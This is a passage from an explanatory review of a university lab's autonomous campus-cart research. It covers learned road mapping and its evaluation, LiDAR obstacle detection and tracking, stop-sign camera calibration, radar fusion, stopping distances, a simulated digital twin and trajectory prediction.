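The scores are mean average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100. A predicted line counts as correct if it is close enough to a real one, based on the average gap between their points, measured in both directions. For each type of line, average precision is higher when a model finds more of the real lines and adds fewer false ones. The final score averages the results over the types of line and over three distance limits, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres.

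When trained on nuScenes, SemVecNet scored 48.8 on that dataset, well below MapTRv2, but still scored 16.2 on Argoverse 2. When trained on Argoverse 2, it fell from 49.0 on that dataset to 12.2 on nuScenes, while MapTRv2 fell from 67.4 to 0. Ranganatha and colleagues attribute SemVecNet's lower score on familiar data to details lost in the semantic map. Differences between the streets in the two datasets also caused errors. Nearly every intersection in Argoverse 2 has a crosswalk, so a model trained there drew too many crosswalks on nuScenes.

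A map that scores 16 is too inaccurate to drive on. The group also ran SemVecNet on campus data without retraining it, and most centrelines and road boundaries looked right. The group didn't score these results because labelling the campus data would have cost too much.

### The 2025 campus study

The group did that labelling for *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving*, published in September 2025. The labelling covered about 3.3 km of road in four areas of campus. The researchers first built a point cloud map and recorded the cart's track as the centre of the lane. Software then placed a boundary 10 feet to each side, and a person corrected the lines and added crosswalks and stop signs. The researchers fine-tuned SemVecNet, an existing model, by training it further on three quarters of the scenes, and kept the rest for testing.

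Fine-tuning raised mean average precision on the campus test scenes from 13.0 to 56.9.

| Road type | Test scenes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 282 | 12.1 | 60.1 |
| Intersection | 144 | 14.4 | 56.1 |
| Loop | 60 | 5.8 | 47.5 |
| Roundabout | 39 | 5.0 | 41.4 |
| Multi-lane road | 6 | 14.9 | 87.9 |
| All | 531 | 13.0 | 56.9 |

The gain is large, but the test was easy because the researchers split the scenes at random within the same four areas, so the model had trained on the roads it was tested on. They kept two frames per second. If each scene is a single frame, the whole dataset is less than 18 minutes of driving, and about 94% of the test frames came directly before or after a training frame. Each predicted map covers 30 by 60 metres, so neighbouring frames contain almost the same stretch of road. A fairer test would have kept one of the four areas out of the training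 data.

Multi-lane roads had the highest score in the table, but that score comes from six scenes and is weak evidence about such roads in general. Roundabouts had the lowest score after fine-tuning, which is unfortunate because a new roundabout was one of the changes that had made the original map useless. Some of the overall gain may also come from learning the group's labelling habits. A model that wasn't trained on labels that follow the 10-foot rule can lose points for putting a boundary somewhere else, even if its choice is reasonable.

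Fine-tuning required a hand-corrected map, so the method saves work only if the model can then map roads that nobody has labelled. The researchers tried this in an area they had left out of both training and testing, but they judged the result by eye, comparing it with an old satellite image and the camera view. The model drew lane dividers, crosswalks and bicycle lanes that matched. At one intersection under construction, it correctly drew a road narrowed by temporary white barriers, but orange traffic markers on the other side hid part of the road, so the model drew jumbled lines there.

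The study also proposed a way to keep a map current. As the cart drives, the software converts each predicted line to map coordinates and adds one to the count of every half-metre cell the line crosses. Cells with high counts become the new lines, so an error in a single frame should disappear. The software then divides the map into 30-metre squares and, for each square, calculates the average precision of the new lines against the old map. It marks squares with low precision for a person to check and, if necessary, correct.

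A low score can mean that the road has changed or that the model has drawn it badly. The model scores 41 on roundabouts it has trained on, so with a strict limit people would have to check many unchanged roundabouts, while a loose limit would miss real changes. The researchers did not measure how often the method made either mistake.

None of the six papers, from the 2020 semantic map to the 2025 study, reports a cart driving itself with the new maps or paths. The researchers did not test the first version of TridentNet on a vehicle, and a person drove the cart while the group collected the 2025 data.

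## Calibrating sensors, tracking road users and simulating the campus

A map doesn't show pedestrians or other vehicles, so the carts had to detect them with LiDAR and cameras, predict where they would go and brake in time. In 2021, Christensen and colleagues described the limits of each step, which left almost no margin at the campus speed limit of 25 mph.

### Telling hills from obstacles

The software looked for obstacles in the LiDAR scan, which also contained points from the road surface. Autoware removed these by working out the LiDAR's tilt, assuming a flat plane at ground level and deleting every point up to a set height above it. This failed on hills. If the road starts to climb at a 10% grade 10 metres ahead of the cart, the road surface 20 metres ahead is a metre above the plane, so the software treats it as an obstacle. Paz and colleagues showed this happening as a cart turned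 left at a three-way intersection.

The group replaced the single plane with several, each covering a different range of distances from the cart. For each range, the RANSAC (random sample consensus) algorithm picks a few points at random, draws a plane through them and counts how many other points lie close to it. After many tries, it keeps the plane with the most points close to it. The software starts with the nearest stretch, treating it as almost level with the cart, and uses each plane's tilt as the starting guess for the next. This works because most roads change slope gradually, but a sharp change within one stretch can still cause errors. The researchers showed hills where the method worked but did not report how many false obstacles it removed overall.

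### Why cars were harder to track than people

Once the ground points are removed, the software groups the remaining points into clusters by how close together they are. A Kalman filter, an algorithm that combines a predicted position with each new measurement, tracks the centre of each cluster from scan to scan and estimates its speed.

This worked well for pedestrians, because a person is small enough that the centre of the visible points is close to the centre of the body. The LiDAR usually detects only one or two sides of a car. If it detects just the back of a car 4.5 metres long, the cluster's centre is more than two metres behind the car's. As the cart drives past, the side of the car comes into view and the cluster's centre shifts forward, so a parked car can appear to move.

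The group tried to correct this by fitting an L shape to each car as seen from above. RANSAC found the line that matched the most points, and the software fitted a second line at right angles to it. The software took the longer line as the side of the car and drew a box the size of a typical vehicle. But if the LiDAR detected the whole back of a car and only a short piece of its side, the software mistook the back for the side and turned the box by 90 degrees. Paz and colleagues also found that clear L shapes were rare in practice. Without a known orientation, a cluster of points is enough for the cart to stop behind a car, but it is a poor basis for predicting where the car will go.

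Neural networks were better at estimating a car's centre and size. However, most of those that worked from LiDAR needed 32 or 64 beams, while the carts had only 16, and the group had no labelled data from its own sensors to train one. The group therefore used a network only on the camera images. The software projected each LiDAR cluster into the image and gave it the label of the object the network had found there, such as a car or a pedestrian. If the calibration was inaccurate, the cluster could land on the wrong object.

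### Calibration as maintenance

The carts' cameras needed intrinsic calibration, which measures a camera's optical properties, and extrinsic calibration, which measures its position and angle relative to the LiDAR. The team did both by hand at first. It photographed a checkerboard for the intrinsic calibration, and for the extrinsic calibration someone had to pick out more than nine points at various distances and match them between the image and the sparse LiDAR scan. Vibration from a single run could undo this work, and Christensen and colleagues wrote that calibration took up most of their time in field tests.

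In *Auto-calibration Method Using Stop Signs for Urban Autonomous Driving Applications*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2020) measured how much a camera's focal length changed on a drive around campus by calibrating the camera with a checkerboard at the start and at three later stops.

| Distance driven | Horizontal focal length | Change since start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 1,810 pixels | |
| 2.6 km | 1,870 pixels | 3.3% |
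| 4.5 km | 1,919 pixels | 6.0% |
| 12.0 km | 1,935 pixels | 6.9% |

The highest and lowest values differ by about 6.5% of the average. Christensen and colleagues attribute this variation to a drive of 4.69 miles, but that figure covers only the last leg of a 7.47-mile drive.

Han and colleagues also drove over one, three and ten speed bumps and found no change larger than the checkerboard's error of 1–2%. They concluded that calibration depends more on distance than on single jolts. But distance alone does not explain the table, because most of the change came in the first 4.5 km. A camera that warmed up and then settled would produce the same pattern, but they did not report temperatures.

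### Calibrating with stop signs

A cart cannot stop every few kilometres to be calibrated with a checkerboard, so the group looked for an object of known size along the road. It tried licence plates, but they were small and blurry in the images. Stop signs are larger, have standard dimensions and do not move. Vehicles also slow down near them, which reduces blur.

A neural network finds a stop sign in the image. The software then isolates the red area and traces its octagonal outline to a fraction of a pixel. To find the octagon's edges, the RANSAC algorithm draws lines through random pairs of outline points and keeps the line with the most points within half a pixel. It removes those points and repeats until it has eight lines. In poor light, an optional step moves each line to where the colour changes most sharply. The eight lines can cross in up to 28 places, so the software keeps only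 the crossings near the ends of the edges. It rejects the sign unless these crossings form the eight corners of a plausible octagon. This check removes signs partly hidden by other objects.

The next step compares the corners in the image with their known positions on a real sign:

*s*·*m* = *H*·*M*, with *H* = *A*·[*r*₁ *r*₂ *t*]

Here *M* is a corner's position on the sign, *m* is its position in the image and *s* is a scale factor. *A* contains the camera's focal lengths, *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the directions of the sign's horizontal and vertical axes as seen from the camera, and *t* is the sign's position. The eight corners determine *H* up to its scale. Because the sign's axes are perpendicular and *r*₁ and *r*₂ have the same length, the first two columns of *H*, *h*₁ and *h*₂, must satisfy

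*h*₁ᵀ*B* *h*₂ = 0 and *h*₁ᵀ*B* *h*₁ = *h*₂ᵀ*B* *h*₂, where *B* = *A*⁻ᵀ*A*⁻¹

The researchers assumed that the camera's optical centre was exactly in the middle of the image. That leaves two unknowns, the horizontal and vertical focal lengths, and each sign gives two equations. In effect, the software looks for the focal lengths at which the shape in the image could be a regular octagon seen from an angle.

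One sign gives a noisy answer, so the software calibrates on batches of signs and uses a Kalman filter to update a running estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + *K* × (batch result − old estimate)

*K* is between 0 and 1 and is larger when the batch is more reliable. If the old estimate is 1,800 pixels, a batch gives 1,900, and *K* is 0.2, the new estimate is 1,820.

The group tested the method on images from two front cameras. For the driver-side camera, 444 of 1,507 detected signs passed the checks, and the estimated focal length came within 5% of the checkerboard value. Because the checkerboard value is itself uncertain, the true error could be from 3% to 7%. A camera calibrated only at the start of the campus drive would have been about 3% off at the first stop and 5–6% off at the next two. The stop-sign method was therefore only slightly better than not recalibrating, and only later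 in the drive.

The method may also be slow to respond. The group counted 43 stop signs on the 12 km drive and estimated about 122 detections per kilometre, since a camera photographs each sign many times. At that rate, 1,507 detections take about 12 km of driving, and the focal length had changed by 6.9% over that distance. The filter may settle sooner, but the method assumes that the focal length stays constant until it settles.

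### Aligning cameras with the LiDAR

For extrinsic calibration, a team member held a black rectangular board in front of an off-white wall. The LiDAR's beams sweep horizontally, so they can miss a horizontal edge that falls between two of them. Turning the board by 30 to 60 degrees made several beams cross every edge. The software fitted a line to the crossings on each edge, and the points where the four lines met gave the board's corners in three dimensions. An edge detector found the same corners in the camera image. The team could collect more than 60 matching points in a minute by moving the board around.

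The software then searched for the camera position and angle that gave the lowest reprojection error, the distance in pixels between where a corner appears in the image and where the calibration would place it. The error was typically 2 to 4 pixels. Three pixels correspond to less than 0.1 degrees, or about 8 cm at 50 metres, which the group considered acceptable.

Actual errors were sometimes much larger, because the board had to stay close enough for several beams to hit each edge. Over a narrow range of distances, an error in the camera's position can cancel out an error in its angle. Suppose the software places the camera 10 cm too far to the left and turns it 1.9 degrees too far to the right. The two errors cancel at 3 metres, so a board held there gives a low reprojection error. At 30 metres, the same calibration is off by 90 cm, enough to put a pedestrian's label on the wrong cluster.

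A larger board would have let the team measure from further away. Without one, they could run the calculation several times and pick the result that looked right at various distances. They could also keep the camera's position fixed and correct only the angle, since vibration moved the camera very little.

### Radar on a public dataset

Radar can detect vehicles at long range, so the group tested whether it would improve tracking. The test used a small part of nuScenes, which includes radar recordings, and covered only cars up to 50 metres away. The accuracy score in the table falls when the tracker misses cars, reports cars that aren't there or confuses one car with another.

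| Method | Tracking accuracy (higher is better) | Position error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR only | 0.496 | 1.002 |
| Radar also updates the car's position | 0.446 | 1.287 |
| Radar raises confidence that the car exists | 0.509 | 1.002 |
| Radar counts as another sighting of the car | 0.499 | 0.968 |

Using radar to update the position made tracking worse. A Kalman filter assumes that a sensor's errors centre on the true value, but the radar returns peaked about a metre from the car's centre and pulled the estimate away from it. Using radar only as evidence that a car existed avoided this problem, but Christensen and colleagues called the gain negligible. Radar missed many of the cars, and the tracker already discarded most false detections because they did not persist from scan to scan.

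The experiment provides little evidence about radar's main advantage. People had labelled the dataset using LiDAR, so the group could not test radar at distances where LiDAR performs poorly.

### Seeing, predicting and stopping

In tests on downhill roads, an emergency stop from 25 mph took 27.7 metres and 4.4 seconds. The LiDAR could detect objects reliably only up to about 30 metres. Its 16 beams are 2 degrees apart, so at that distance they are about a metre apart and only one or two hit a car. That leaves 2.3 metres, which a cart at 25 mph covers in 0.2 seconds. Unless the stopping distance already includes the software's reaction time, the cart would have to recognise an obstacle and start braking within that time.

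With a 5% focal-length error, an object that appears 50 metres away in the camera images could be as close as 47.6 metres. Han and colleagues considered this error safe because 47.6 metres is still well beyond the stopping distance.

Prediction was a tighter limit because the software could predict a pedestrian's movements for one to three seconds at best, less than the 4.4 seconds needed to stop. By the time it predicted that someone would step into the road, a cart at full speed might be too close to stop. Wrong predictions had already been one of the main reasons for interventions on the mail runs.

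The cart can stop much sooner and in less distance at lower speeds. If it brakes equally hard at every speed, stopping from 15 mph takes about 10 metres and 2.6 seconds. Stopping from 3.6 metres per second, the mail cart's average speed when the software is driving, takes about 3 metres and 1.4 seconds.

Christensen and colleagues estimated that the cart must detect approaching cars at least 150 metres away to enter a busy street from a side road. That is five times the LiDAR's reliable range, and slowing the cart down does not help. At 35 mph, a car covers 150 metres in about 10 seconds but 30 metres in less than two. The vehicle in front also blocks the view of cameras and LiDAR, which was another reason the group was interested in radar.

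### A digital twin of the campus

Testing such situations on real roads is slow and sometimes dangerous, and replaying a recorded drive cannot show what would have happened if a cyclist had turned the other way. The group therefore began building a digital twin, a virtual copy of the campus in which it could change the traffic.

A drone took more than 1,400 photographs on two flights over 0.38 square kilometres, with each pixel covering 1.8 cm of ground. The team used these and public satellite images to model the roads on about 70% of the campus for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Lane markings broke where the drone and satellite images met, and public maps could be off by about 50 cm. The software that turned the photographs into a 3D model sometimes removed poles, power lines and traffic signs as noise.

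The carts' navigation software could connect to the simulator, so the twin was useful for testing route planning. It was less useful for testing detection, because simulated camera images and LiDAR scans still differed from real ones. The group partly avoided this problem by simulating the semantic maps that TridentNet uses, so the twin could test TridentNet's paths without realistic images. Because the simulated maps were correctly labeled, these tests could not show how the system would respond to detection errors, such as a missed pedestrian.

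### Detection, prediction and planning since 2021

The clearest later progress is in predicting road users' paths. In *OSM vs HD Maps*, Liao, Doshi and colleagues (2023) used Argoverse 2 to train an existing model, HiVT, to predict six seconds ahead from five seconds of past movement. They compared HD maps with OpenStreetMap. The model could propose up to six paths, and the researchers scored only the one closest to the actual path.

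| Map | Average error | Error after six seconds | More than 2 m off after six seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| HD map | 0.93 m | 1.88 m | 28% |
| OpenStreetMap | 1.04 m | 2.24 m | 32% |
| No map | 1.66 m | 4.12 m | 47% |

OpenStreetMap gave most of the benefit of an HD map. The choice of map mattered for predicting cars, especially at intersections, but made little difference for pedestrians and cyclists, who often ignore lanes. Better maps are therefore unlikely to solve the carts' main prediction problem.

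Six seconds is longer than an emergency stop takes, and it is the figure Christensen gave in the 2024 Notre Dame lecture. But a cart has to act without knowing which of the six paths is right, and even the best one was often more than 2 metres off. The study also used the dataset's prepared tracks instead of the noisier ones from a cart's own LiDAR, so it does not show that the carts themselves can predict six seconds ahead.

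As of March 2026, the Autonomous Vehicle Laboratory's publication list has nothing newer than October 2024 and no later paper on detection, prediction or planning. This is weak evidence that the work stopped, since the list also omits the group's 2025 mapping study. The lab's *Team* page from April 2026 lists three students working on combining radar with cameras and others working on trajectory prediction and behavioural planning, but gives no results.

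The 30-metre detection limit has probably changed little on carts with the original LiDAR, which the group still used in its 2025 mapping experiments. The laboratory says on its undated projects page that it also has solid-state LiDARs, but that detectors trained on public datasets usually perform poorly on its sensors. On the same page, it describes using predictions reliably in planning as an open problem and says the best learned planners need more computing power than the vehicles carry.
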